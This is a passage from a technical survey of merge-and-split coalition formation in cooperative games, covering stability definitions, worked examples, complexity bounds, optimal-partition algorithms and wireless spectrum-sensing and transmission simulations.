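Devices in wireless networks, too, can cooperate well within a group and poorly across groups. Saad and colleagues simulated six mobile users who formed three pairs. Each pair gained by cooperating, but users from different pairs were so far apart that exchanging data would have used up all their transmission power. Any coalition across the pairs was therefore worth 0, and the three pairs were strictly D_c-stable. In general, whether such a partition exists depends on where the users are.

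In *Coalitional Game Framework for Multicast in Wireless Networks*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) study users who download the same file. Members of a coalition share the cost of one transmission, but all receive it at the slowest member's rate.

Suppose two slow users need one minute to receive the file, and two fast users can receive it r times as fast. Each user's receiving time costs 1 per minute, as does each transmission. A fast user who downloads alone adds 2/r to the total cost. One who joins a slow user adds only 1, for a minute of receiving, because the slow user needs the transmission anyway. Keeping the two groups apart is therefore strictly better only if r is greater than 2. When r = 2, one fast user and one slow user have the same total cost together or apart, so the partition is only weakly D_c-stable.

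In numerical examples, Yadav and colleagues find that users prefer to download separately when their rates vary greatly, and to form the grand coalition when their rates are similar. D_c-stable partitions appear when the rates vary moderately.

### Games without a strictly D_c-stable partition

Some games have no D_c-stable partition, even in the weak sense. Apt and Radzik give a three-player example in which coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 2, 5 and 6. Only a partition into a pair and a single player could be D_c-stable, because it has the highest total value, 7. But if players 1 and 2 form the pair, the crossing condition fails for players 2 and 3, who are worth 5 together and only 2 + 2 = 4 separately. The same problem arises with the other two pairs.

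The process can therefore stop with any of the three pairs, depending on the order of the steps. The total is always 7, but if the pair splits its value equally, each member gets 2.5 and the third player gets 2.

In other games, weakly D_c-stable partitions exist, but the process can end in a partition that is not one of them. In the four-player game where {1,2} is worth 3 and every other coalition is worth its number of members, the partitions {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,2}, {3}, {4} both have the highest total worth, 5, and are weakly D_c-stable. Neither is strictly D_c-stable because several comparisons are tied. For example, players 1 and 3 are worth 2 both together and apart, so the process can stop at {1,3}, {2,4}.

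A small change removes these traps. Suppose {3,4} is worth 2.1 instead of 2, and every coalition with members from both pairs is worth 0.1 less. All the comparisons are now strict. For instance, players 1 and 3 are worth 1.9 together and 2 apart. The process then reaches {1,2}, {3,4} from all fifteen partitions. In the original game, it cannot leave nine of the other fourteen: the partition {1,2}, {3}, {4} and the eight where it gets stuck at a total of 4.

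The process can end in different partitions even when only one has the highest total. Apt and Radzik show this with a three-player version of the game, in which {1,2}, {3} has a total of 4 and every other partition has a total of 3. The process can still stop at {1,3}, {2}. This example contradicts a later theorem in their paper, which implies that a partition with a higher total than all others must be the only merge-and-split-proof one.

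All sequences can also end in the same partition when no D_c-stable partition exists. In another of Apt and Radzik's four-player games, {1,2} and {3,4} are worth 4 each, {1,3} is worth 3, the grand coalition is worth 6, and every other coalition is worth its number of members. Every sequence ends at {1,2}, {3,4}. For example, {1,3} and {2,4} can merge into the grand coalition, raising the total from 5 to 6, and then split into {1,2} and {3,4}, raising it to 8.

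But {1,2}, {3,4} is not D_c-stable, because players 1 and 3 are worth 3 together and only 1 each alone. With equal shares, neither would want to leave, since each already gets 2 and would get only 1.5 with the other. The partition fails because the comparison leaves out what they gain from their current partners.

The inside condition can also be stricter than necessary. Suppose each of three players is worth 1 alone, any pair is worth 1 in total, and all three together are worth 4. Every sequence ends in the grand coalition, since all three players can merge at once. But two players do worse as a pair than alone, so the grand coalition fails the inside condition. This is a special case of an example by Apt and Witzel in which no D_c-stable partition exists.

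### Does the process always reach a D_c-stable partition?

Engineers often omit the word "strictly" when they state the uniqueness theorem. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* states that merges and splits always lead to the D_c-stable partition if it exists, and Bacci and colleagues add that this holds regardless of how the algorithm is implemented. *Physical Layer Security* (2009), *Distributed Coalition Formation Games for Secure Wireless Transmission* (2009) and *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* (2010) make similar claims.

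These claims are correct for Apt and Witzel's strict definition if the algorithm allows all the necessary splits. They are false for the weak definition, as the four-player game that stops at {1,3}, {2,4} shows. The distinction is easy to miss because *Physical Layer Security* and *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* explain D_c-stability as players having no interest in leaving, which is also true in a tie. In 2008, Saad and colleagues had correctly limited the result to strictly D_c-stable partitions.

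In *Coalitional Game Framework for Content Distribution Using Device-to-device Communication*, MVS, Shrivastava and Kasbekar (2019) study phones that can download a file from a base station and pass it on to others nearby. If the phones are in distant clusters, relaying a file within a cluster may save energy while relaying it between clusters wastes energy. They distinguish the strict and weak versions and say that their conditions guarantee a strictly D_c-stable partition, but two of the three conditions allow equality, and they prove only the weak version.

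Ties can easily occur in this game. Two phones in the same cluster that have not requested a file are worth 0 whether apart or together, so they gain nothing by merging or splitting. The final partition can then depend on whether they start together, even if this has no effect on energy use.

A group can still gain by leaving a strictly D_c-stable partition. In Aumann and Dreze's game with values 0, 8 and 9, the grand coalition is strictly D_c-stable under the total-value test, so every sequence ends there. Yet with equal shares, any two players would gain by leaving together. Some pair would gain under any other division of the 9 too, because giving every pair at least 8 would require a total of 12.

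D_c-stability does not reflect this problem because the grand coalition keeps any two players together, so C and C[P] are both the same pair. The comparison leaves out the third player, with whom the pair would no longer have to share. In slides on their approach, Apt and Witzel warn that one has to check, for each comparison relation, whether the resulting notion of stability matches what people intuitively consider stable.

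## How much computation and how many steps can it take at worst?

The total computation in a merge-and-split process depends on how hard each step is to find and how many steps the process takes. Some games allow only a modest number of steps, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. In other games, every step is easy to find, but the number of steps can double with each extra player.

### How many merges and splits are there to check?

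A partition with k coalitions allows 2ᵏ − k − 1 merges, one for every set of two or more coalitions. Only k(k − 1)/2 of these merges join two coalitions. A coalition with s members can split in Bell(s) − 1 ways, where the Bell number Bell(s) is the number of partitions of s players. Only 2ˢ⁻¹ − 1 of these splits have exactly two parts.

| Possible steps | All | Two coalitions or parts only |
|---|---|---|
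| Merges of 20 coalitions | 1,048,555 | 190 |
| Splits of a coalition with 10 members | 115,974 | 511 |

In the worst case, the players have to check every possible merge. If only one union would benefit its members, the players can't tell which one it is from the values of the others, so they may check it last.

Splits share many of their parts, which makes them easier to check. The 115,974 splits of a ten-member coalition use only 1,022 different parts. With a fixed division rule, the players can work out the payoffs in each part once and discard any part that would make a member worse off. They then have to find remaining parts that together include every member exactly once.

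Pairwise merging takes much less computation. If 20 players start alone, they first evaluate 190 pairs. After each merge, they evaluate only the new coalition with each of the others, because they already know the results for the remaining pairs. Even if they keep merging until one coalition remains, they evaluate only 361 unions in total.

### Are pairwise merges and two-way splits enough?

If the players consider only pairwise merges and two-way splits, they may stop at a partition that everyone would like to leave. This happened in the earlier game, where the players needed a three-way merge to improve on it.

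Raising the limit on how many coalitions may merge at once doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 20 players, each starting alone, produce 20 together and nothing in any smaller group. With a limit of 19, there are 1,048,554 merges to check, and none makes anyone better off. A merge of all 20 would take everyone from 0 to 1 under equal shares. This game is superadditive, so pairwise merges can fail to reach a better partition even when merging never reduces total value.

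In some games, the Pareto test requires a multi-way step where the total-value test does not. Suppose a single player is worth 3, any pair is worth 3.5 and all three players together are worth 6, with each coalition's value shared equally among its members. In the grand coalition, each player gets 2, and a three-way split would give each 3. Under the total-value test, two two-way splits lead to the same result, raising the total from 6 to 6.5 and then to 9. Under the Pareto test, the first of these splits fails because the two players who stay together would drop from 2 to 1.75 each.

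The same can happen with merges. Suppose player 1 is worth 4 alone, players 2 and 3 are worth 1 each alone and 2 together, player 1 and either of the others are worth 6, and all three are worth 15. With equal shares, player 1 won't merge with just one of the others, because 3 is less than 4. But merging all three gives everyone 5.

Players can save time by checking pairwise merges and two-way splits first, and larger merges and splits only when none of these passes the Pareto test. They still have to rule out all the larger ones to confirm that no step remains.

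### How many steps can there be?

Merges alone take at most n − 1 steps, because each merge reduces the number of coalitions by at least one. Splits alone have the same limit, so a longer process must include both merges and splits. In a superadditive game, no coalition can split, so the process always stops within n − 1 steps.

No partition can appear twice, so there are at most Bell(n) − 1 steps. The Pareto test gives a much lower limit for large n if a fixed division rule makes each player's payoff depend only on that player's own coalition. A player can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, since each of the other n − 1 players is either in or out. The player can therefore receive at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ different payoffs. Because the payoff never falls, it can rise at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times. Every step raises at least one player's payoff, so there are at most

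n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) steps.

| Players | Limit from the number of partitions | Limit from payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 28 |
| 10 | 115,974 | 5,110 |
| 20 | about 51.7 trillion | 10,485,740 |

The payoff limit is the lower of the two from six players onwards.

If no player is ever indifferent between two coalitions, the limit falls further, to 2ⁿ − 2 steps. In that case, all members of a coalition gain whenever it breaks up or merges into a larger one, so none of them ever returns to it. Each coalition can therefore form at most once, and one that exists at the start cannot form again. Every step forms at least one of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, and at least one of these already exists at the start. For 20 players, the limit is 1,048,574 steps.

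The limit is also lower if there are few possible payoffs. With m possible payoffs per player, the process takes at most n(m − 1) steps. If players only rate coalitions as good or bad, for example, it stops within n steps.

These payoff limits don't apply when players share the surplus of each merge as it happens, because the same coalition can then give its members different payoffs at different times. They don't apply to the total-value test either, since it allows individual payoffs to fall.

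### Can the process really take that long?

A simple game comes within a factor of n of the general payoff limit. Player 1 receives the whole value of its coalition, and the other players always receive 0. The table shows a possible sequence with four players.

| Step | New partition | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0 |
| Player 2 joins | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1 |
| Player 3 joins | {1,2,3}, {4} | 2 |
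| Player 2 leaves | {1,3}, {2}, {4} | 3 |
| Player 4 joins | {1,3,4}, {2} | 4 |
| Player 2 joins | {1,2,3,4} | 5 |
| Player 3 leaves | {1,2,4}, {3} | 6 |
| Player 2 leaves | {1,4}, {2}, {3} | 7 |

Player 1 passes through all eight coalitions he or she can belong to, gaining or losing one partner at a time. Such an ordering is called a Gray code, and one exists for any number of partners. With n players, the process can therefore take 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 steps, which is 511 for ten players and 524,287 for twenty.

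Every step is a pairwise merge or a two-way split, so each is easy to find. Every step also raises total value, so the process can take just as long under the total-value test.

Yet players 1 and 4 could have merged at the start, giving player 1 a payoff of 7 in one step. The process takes so long only because the players keep accepting small improvements.

Zech and Bullinger found a similar contrast in *additively separable* games, where each player assigns a number to every other player and receives the sum of the numbers they assigned to their partners. They studied moves by single players that benefit the mover and harm no one. In their construction, groups of players rearrange themselves like the digits of a binary counter. Each group moves only after the groups below it have finished all their moves, and those groups then start again, so each extra group at least doubles the number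 of moves. With 20 groups, the game has 231 players and can take at least 524,288 moves.

They also proved that if everyone starts alone, the players can reach the same final partition in n − k moves, where n is the number of players and k is the number of final coalitions. Each final coalition contains exactly one player who never moved. The others can join that player directly, in the order of their last moves in the long sequence. Every move in this shortcut merges a single player with a coalition, so pairwise merges that harm no one are enough. But to find the shortcut this way, the players must first know where the long sequence ends.

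Zech and Bullinger trace the long sequences to players who like someone who is indifferent to them. If s of the n players are in this position, a suitable order takes at most sˢ + n moves. With 20 players and s = 3, the limit is 47 moves.

Processes in which players don't need their old partners' consent can also take many moves. *Topological Distance Games* (2022) constructs additively separable games with 2k + 1 players that can take at least 2ᵏ moves, even though no player dislikes another. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) studies a class of games that take at most 2n² moves if the players are arranged along a path, but can take exponentially many on a tree. Its exponential example does not work if players always choose their best available move, and the paper conjectures that this rule could make convergence much faster.

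Finding a short sequence can be difficult. According to *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022), it is NP-hard to decide whether players who start alone can reach a stable partition within a given number of steps, for several kinds of moves in additively separable games. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

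### How hard is it to find an improvement?

Finding one better partition proves that a partition is not Pareto-optimal, but confirming that none exists can be much harder. In *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) proved that checking whether a partition is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. This holds even if every two players value each other equally and no player is indifferent to another.

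The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of the available triples together cover each element of a set exactly once. Suppose there are six elements, each represented by its own player. These six players start in one coalition, where each receives 0.2 from each of the other five, or 1 in total. Each triple has three further players, w, x and y. Player w starts alone, while x and y start as a pair and receive 3 each.

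Player y can leave x and join the three element players in its triple, who are worth 1 each to y, so y still receives 3. Player w can then join x and rise from 0 to 3, while x stays at 3. The three element players rise from 1 to 1.4. But the other three element players now have only two partners each and fall to 0.4, unless they form a new coalition with the y of another triple at the same time. The change therefore leaves no one worse off only if the chosen triples cover all six elements exactly once. With more elements, more coalitions have to change at once, and the players can't reach the new partition through smaller improvements.

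Even finding one permitted split can be hard. Every other partition is a split of the grand coalition, so the grand coalition has a Pareto-improving split exactly when it is not Pareto-optimal. *Pareto Optimality in Coalition Formation* (Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein, 2013) proved that checking whether the grand coalition is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete in general hedonic games, even if players are never indifferent.

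In this model, players list only the coalitions that are at least as good for them as being alone. If everyone starts alone, a permitted merge must create a listed coalition, so the players can check merges by going through their lists. They can check two-way splits the same way, since both parts must be listed. Splits into three or more parts are harder to check because the players have to find several listed coalitions that together include each member of the original coalition exactly once.

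Finding a Pareto-optimal partition can be easier than checking whether a given one is Pareto-optimal. If players are never indifferent, *serial dictatorship* finds one: a player forms his or her favourite coalition, then one of the remaining players does the same with those who are left, and so on. Any other partition would make at least one of the players who chose worse off. But the players they choose may end up worse off than they would be alone. For example, if player 1 wants to pair with player 2, player 1 can force the pairing even if player 2 would rather be alone.

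In general hedonic games, a dictator can avoid this problem by choosing only coalitions that the other members also accept. But in additively separable games, a player can have too many possible coalitions to search.

The table shows how hard it is to find a Pareto-optimal partition in which no one is worse off than alone, and to check whether a given partition is Pareto-optimal. It combines results from both papers.

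| How players judge a coalition | Finding such a partition | Checking a partition |
|---|---|---|
| By a ranked list, with ties | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| By a ranked list, without ties | Fast | coNP-complete |
| By their one partner, as in roommate games | Fast | Fast |
| By its worst member | Fast | Fast |
| By its size | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| By adding up the values of its members | NP-hard | coNP-complete |

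*Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) shows that Pareto improvements can be hard to find even when only a moderate number are possible. The additively separable games in the paper use whole-number values no greater than 3. If all n players start alone with a payoff of 0, their total payoff can never exceed 3n(n − 1). Each improvement raises that total by at least 1, so there can be at most 1,140 improvements with 20 players.

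Bullinger proved that in these games it is NP-hard to find a Pareto-optimal partition in which no one is worse off than alone. If each improvement were quick to find, the players could reach such a partition quickly, so finding a Pareto improvement must be NP-hard too.

*Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) studies how to assign players to places in a network and proves that comparing an allocation with every alternative is essentially the fastest way to check whether it is Pareto optimal. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a common conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

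### How does the Preference Refinement Algorithm work?

Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein's algorithm considers whole partitions instead of separate merges and splits. It gives each player a minimum payoff and raises these minimums until no further increase is possible:

1. Set each player's minimum to his or her payoff alone. The partition in which everyone is alone meets all the minimums.
2. Choose a player and raise that player's minimum.
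3. Search for a partition that meets everyone's minimum.
4. If there is one, keep the new minimum. If not, restore the old one and rule out that payoff, and any higher one, for this player.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no minimum can rise, then choose a partition that meets them all.

The result is always Pareto-optimal. If another partition made one player better off and no one worse off, it would still meet every minimum after that player's minimum was raised, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

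In the earlier six-player circle, merges and splits could stop at a partition where everyone gets 2, although another gives everyone 3. The algorithm avoids this trap even if it first reaches the same partition:

| Change | Minimums of players 1 to 6 | Partition that meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Everyone alone |
| Raise each minimum to 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} |
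| Raise player 1's minimum to 3 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | {6,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} |
| Raise the others' minimums to 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | {6,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} |

In the third row, the search replaces all three pairs at once.

The result can still depend on the order in which the players' minimums are raised. Suppose {1,2} is worth 1, {1,3} is worth 2 and every other coalition is worth 0. Raising player 2's minimum first leads to {1,2}, and player 3's minimum then has to stay at 0. Raising player 3's minimum first leads to {1,3}.

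Raising the minimums in turn, one level at a time, can produce a fairer result than serial dictatorship. In a four-player example from Aziz and colleagues, every player's favourite coalition has three members, so serial dictatorship always leaves one player alone, which is that player's worst outcome. Raising the minimums in turn produces {1,2} and {3,4}, which gives every player their fourth choice out of eight.

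However, raising a player's minimum payoff one level at a time can take many searches. With 20 players, each player can have up to 524,288 different payoffs, so a single player could require 524,287 searches. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes at most 19 searches per player, or 380 for all 20.

The main difficulty is the search in step 3. Known matching methods make it fast for roommates, but it is NP-hard for general hedonic games with ties. Bullinger explains why the algorithm also has difficulty with additively separable games. In these games, it is easy to check whether everyone can have a favourite coalition. But the algorithm has to check whether everyone can have one that is good enough, and a preference that treats all good-enough coalitions as equal may no longer be additively separable.

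The algorithm can also start from an existing partition, with current payoffs as the minimums, so players could use it after merges and splits have stopped. Aziz and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that players can also interrupt the algorithm at any time and use the best result so far.

### How does this compare with searching for the highest total value?

*Coalition structure generation* is the problem of finding a partition with the highest total value. Unlike merge-and-split, it doesn't require a sequence of steps that the players would accept. *A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2016) describes two main kinds of exact method.

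*Dynamic programming* solves the problem for small groups first and reuses the answers for larger ones. It starts by storing the value of each single player. Then, from pairs upward, it compares each group's own value with the sum of the stored values for each way of dividing the group in two, and stores the highest.

In the earlier four-player game, {1,2} is worth 3 and every other coalition is worth its number of members. The method stores 3 for {1,2} and 2 for {3,4}, then adds them to find the highest total, 5, whereas merges and splits can stop at a total of 4.

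Dynamic programming only has to check two-way splits because the values it stores already account for further splits. Suppose again that three players are worth 1 each alone, 0 in any pair and 2 all together. The method stores 2 for each pair because its members can separate, so it finds a total of 1 + 2 = 3, even though no two-way split of the grand coalition would pass the total-value test.

With n players, the method checks (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2 two-way splits, so its running time grows in proportion to 3ⁿ. It checks 28,501 splits for ten players and about 1.74 billion for twenty, whereas twenty players have 51.7 trillion possible partitions. The method gives no answer until it has finished.

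*Anytime* methods search through partitions and keep the best one found so far, so the players can stop the search early. The methods can skip large groups of partitions that cannot beat the current best, but their worst-case running time grows in proportion to nⁿ.

Dynamic programming can also find a Pareto-optimal partition when the division rule is fixed. The players replace each coalition's value with its members' total gain over their current payoffs, and exclude every coalition in which someone would lose. The partition with the highest new total leaves no one worse off. It is also Pareto-optimal, because any partition that improved on it would have a higher total. In the six-player circle, this raises each player's payoff directly from 2 to 3.

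*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by examining splits only for selected coalition sizes. With four players, sizes 2 and 4 are enough. Splitting the grand coalition gives either two pairs or a single player and a group of three. Splitting the pairs then gives every other partition. The method can therefore skip the splits of three-player coalitions, which are 12 of the 25 possible two-way splits.

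The method also calculates an upper limit for each combination of coalition sizes by adding up the highest values of coalitions with those sizes. In the four-player game, a coalition of three and a single player can be worth at most 3 + 1 = 4 together. Once the method has found a partition worth 5, it can ignore all partitions with those sizes.

Without this second shortcut, the program took 1.0 second for 20 players and 7.9 seconds for 22, about a third as long as an established dynamic programming method. But its worst-case running time grows in proportion to 3ⁿ for n players. If the time triples with each extra player, 30 players would take about 14 hours and 40 would take about 97 years.

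Without any assumption about the values, an exact method must check all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, because a single unchecked one could be worth more than all the others combined. Its computation therefore grows at least exponentially with the number of players, n. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) instead assumes that coalition values follow a simple random model, and shows that fast approximate methods are then very likely to find a partition close to the best. This does not guarantee a good result in games whose values follow a different pattern.

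Even if the players know which partition has the highest total, they still have to agree on how to share that total. Riley and colleagues extend dynamic programming to identify the coalitions that matter for this. The players can then choose payoffs that minimise the cost each departing member must face to deter any group from leaving. This minimum is 1 in Aumann and Dreze's game, where coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 0, 8 and 9. If all three share the 9 equally, any two receive 6 together and could get 8 by leaving, so a cost of 1 each removes their gain.

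## How quickly does it converge in simulations and applications?

Engineers have tried merge-and-split mainly on wireless networks, where devices may have to organise themselves without a central controller. In the simulations below, networks of up to 50 devices settle into small coalitions. The studies report how much the devices gain but not how long the process runs or how many steps it takes, though their results give some idea of both.

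### Detecting a signal together

Unlicensed radio users may transmit on a frequency while its licence holder is silent, so they first have to check for the licence holder's signal. Missing the signal causes interference, while a false alarm wastes a chance to transmit. In a coalition, the members send their results to the member with the best reception, called the head, and nobody transmits if any member reports a signal. Pooling results this way makes missed signals rarer but false alarms more common.

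*Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* gives a coalition S the value

v(S) = 1 − M − C,

where M is the probability that the coalition misses the signal and C is a penalty for false alarms. If F is the probability of a false alarm and α is the limit on it, then

C = −α² ln(1 − (F/α)²) if F is below α, and C is infinite otherwise.

All members follow the head's decision, so they have the same M and F. Each member therefore receives the whole of v(S) rather than a share of it. Every merge or split must pass the Pareto test.

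Suppose ten users are so close together that their reports always arrive correctly. Alone, each misses the signal 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The limit α is 10%, as in the simulations. A coalition of k users then has M = 0.2ᵏ and F = 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Members | Missed signals | False alarms | Value to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | 0.7999 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 0.9596 |
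| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.9911 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 0.9967 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 4.9% | 0.9969 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 5.9% | 0.9957 |

The first few partners help a lot, but a sixth member increases the penalty more than it reduces missed signals. No coalition can have eleven members, because that would exceed the limit α on the probability of a false alarm. In general, if each user raises a false alarm with probability f, a coalition can have at most ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − f) members, however many users the network has.

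The simulations place the licence holder at the centre of a square 3 km wide and scatter the other users at random. With 50 users, merging and splitting reduce the average probability of missing the signal by 88.45% compared with everyone acting alone, and the largest coalition has at most five members on average. *Coalitional Games for Distributed Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports a reduction of 86.6% with 30 users and a largest coalition of at most four members on average.

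In one run of the 2010 study, 50 users who started alone formed 18 coalitions in the first round, which took at least 32 pairwise merges. The users then moved in random directions at 120 km/h and repeated the process every five seconds, or about every 170 metres. After five minutes, there were 20 coalitions. In the same study, the number of merges and splits per minute, measured over ten minutes, increased with the users' speed.

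In the 2009 study, users 1, 2, 4 and 6 start in one coalition, and user 1 moves away from the others. After 0.8 km, the coalition splits into {1,6} and {2,4}, which raises everyone's payoff from 0.99 to about 0.991. After 1.4 km, users 1 and 6 separate, user 1 joins user 7, and user 6 rejoins users 2 and 4. The adjustment takes two splits and two merges.

### When users only need to be good enough

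*Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* also tests a variant in which the licence holder demands that users detect the signal at least 95% of the time. A coalition that reaches this target stops merging and drops any members it doesn't need. It drops those with the best reception first, because they have the best chance of finding other partners.

This makes coalitions even smaller. In an example with 16 users, five meet the target alone and never look for partners. The process ends with ten coalitions, compared with five in the original version. With 50 users, 87.25% meet the target on average, about three times as many as when everyone acts alone. If the target rises to 99%, 74.1% meet it, about eight times as many as when everyone acts alone.

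Dropping a member is not a Pareto-improving split, so the argument that every step improves the partition no longer applies. In the ten-user example, a pair detects 96% of signals, so a coalition of three would drop one user, whose detection rate would fall from 99.2% to 80%. The process still has to stop, because every coalition that reaches the target removes at least one user from it, and the remaining users can't merge and split forever.

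### Transmitting together

In their 2008 study, Saad and colleagues simulated mobile users who share their antennas to send data to a base station. Each coalition has a fixed power budget of 0.01 watts and has to spend part of it on exchanging data among its members. Its value is

v(S) = |S| × the data rate it can achieve with the remaining power,

or 0 if no power remains. The factor |S| reflects that the coalition can use the time slots of all its members.

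The users merge or split whenever doing so raises total value. They then divide each coalition's surplus above its members' combined stand-alone values, either equally or in proportion to those values. This division does not affect which coalitions form or how quickly, because the decision to merge or split depends only on total value.

Across 10,000 random layouts, the average payoff was up to 26.4% higher than when everyone transmitted alone. The largest gain came with 50 users, who have more potential partners nearby than users in a smaller network.

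In one example, users 2 and 4 are worth 6.51 together, user 6 is worth 3.18 alone, and all three are worth 10.89. Merging therefore adds 1.19 to the total. If they share the surplus over their stand-alone values equally, everyone gains:

| | User 2 | User 4 | User 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| After the merge | 3.36 | 3.42 | 4.10 |

This merge would also pass the Pareto test. According to the tutorial *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, the researchers later switched to the Pareto order so that each user could use its own payoff to judge a step.

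### How close do these partitions come to the best one?

The two spectrum-sensing studies compare their results with the best partition only for networks of up to seven users. Seven users can be partitioned in 877 ways. *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* describes an exhaustive search as intractable for larger networks. More efficient exact methods can handle many more players. For example, the program by Taguelmimt and colleagues found the best partition of 20 players in one second.

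| Study | Test | Users | Gain over acting alone | Comparison with the best partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad and colleagues, 2008 | Total value | Up to 50 | Payoffs up to 26.4% higher | None |
| Saad and colleagues, 2009 | Pareto | Up to 30 | Up to 86.6% fewer missed signals | More missed signals, fewer false alarms |
| *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* | Pareto | Up to 50 | Up to 88.45% fewer missed signals | More missed signals, fewer false alarms |
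| The same study, with a 95% target | Pareto, plus dropping members | Up to 50 | About three times as many users meet the target | At most 3.7 percentage points fewer users meet the target |

In the second and third rows, "best" means the partition with the fewest missed signals among those that keep false alarms below the limit. The users also care about how far below the limit they stay. The gap between the two results therefore reflects both how far merge-and-split falls short of what the users want and how far their goals differ from the planner's.

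In the ten-user example, if everyone starts alone, the users form five pairs, and four of these pairs then merge into two coalitions of four. The process stops after these seven merges because adding the remaining pair to a coalition of four would lower the payoff of the four existing members from 0.9967 to 0.9957.

| Partition | Missed signals, average | False alarms, average | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
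| Two coalitions of four and a pair | 0.93% | 3.6% | 0.9967 for eight users, 0.9596 for two |
| Two coalitions of five | 0.032% | 4.9% | 0.9969 for everyone |
| All ten together | 0.00001% | 9.6% | 0.9754 for everyone |

Everyone would be better off in two coalitions of five, but the users can't reach them because the last two users have already formed a pair. If those two had stayed alone longer, each could have joined one of the coalitions of four. This failure of merge-and-split makes missed signals 29 times as common.

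The planner would instead put all ten users together, since this misses the fewest signals while keeping false alarms just below 10%. By the users' own measure, that partition is worse for everyone than two coalitions of five. Merge-and-split correctly avoids the ten-user coalition, although this counts against the algorithm in the comparison.

Differences among users also contribute to the gap. In the 2009 study's example of seven monitoring stations, a planner would place station 4 with stations 3 and 5. Station 4 would then miss 0.24% of signals, compared with about 0.1% in the coalition it prefers.

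### What makes the process fast?

The search for splits is short when coalitions are small. A coalition of five can split in only 51 ways, so its members can check them all. Coalitions stay small in the sensing game because larger ones raise too many false alarms, and in the transmission game because exchanging data uses up power. Both limits follow from the values of the coalitions, so they do not make the final partition less stable.

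Distance limits the search for merges. In the transmission game, the power that two users need to exchange data grows with the cube of the distance between them. At the simulation's settings, exchanging data over about 0.8 km would use up the whole power budget. A pair farther apart than that has no value, so the two users lose nothing by ignoring each other.

In the sensing game, a distant member's reports often arrive with errors, and a negative report that arrives as a positive one causes a false alarm. With the simulation's settings and a false-alarm rate of 1% per user, a member whose reports are wrong 8.3% of the time would push even a pair over the false-alarm limit. Reports reach this error rate about 1.6 km from the head, so users can restrict their search to that distance without missing a possible merge. A shorter range would save more time but could miss some merges that benefit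 everyone.

Users with good reception have less to gain from cooperating, so they are choosier about partners. According to *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing*, a user 0.8 km from the licence holder can form a pair with someone up to 2.3 km from it. For a user 0.4 km away, the limit is 1.5 km.

Pairwise negotiation, by contrast, is a restriction that the designers chose. Each coalition goes through its neighbours one at a time and merges with the first that agrees. With 50 single users, this takes at most 1,225 attempts in the first pass. But the users never test a merge of three or more coalitions, so such a merge could still benefit everyone in the final partition.

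In the sensing game, this restriction can't prevent the first merge. The benefit of adding a given user shrinks as the coalition grows, because fewer missed signals are left to prevent and the penalty rises more steeply. So if the user with the best reception gains by merging with several single users at once, it must also gain by merging with at least one of them. That partner gains too, since alone it was no better off than the user with the best reception.

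Later merges have no such guarantee. The coalition with the best receiver may be small and have a lower payoff than its neighbours. Those neighbours might refuse to join it one at a time but agree to join all together. *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* nevertheless describes every final partition as one that no merge or split can improve. Without a final check of larger merges, this is certain only for pairwise merges.

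Coalitions also stop looking for splits as soon as they find one that passes the test. The final partition is just as stable, because the process ends only when no acceptable split remains. But stopping early can change which partition the users reach, and another split might have led to a better one. It saves no time in the last round, when no split passes.

In some applications, users never need to check for splits. *Distributed Cooperative Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) studies a sensing game in which no splits occur because players always prefer larger coalitions. Pairs of neighbouring coalitions keep merging until some players run out of bandwidth or power, so the process takes at most n − 1 steps. Merging only in pairs is again a restriction rather than a property of the game.

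Networks with moving users save time by starting each round from the current partition. If only a few users have moved far, only a few coalitions need to change. Users can also repeat the process more often when they notice many changes and less often when they notice few.

But with this shortcut, the Pareto test no longer guarantees that users do at least as well as they would alone. Suppose two users form a pair that is worth 0.95 to each, and the first then moves to where it could get 0.97 alone. If the second would get only 0.80 alone, the second vetoes the split. To restore the guarantee, users would have to start each round alone or let any user who would do better alone leave.

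### How much depends on the chosen value function?

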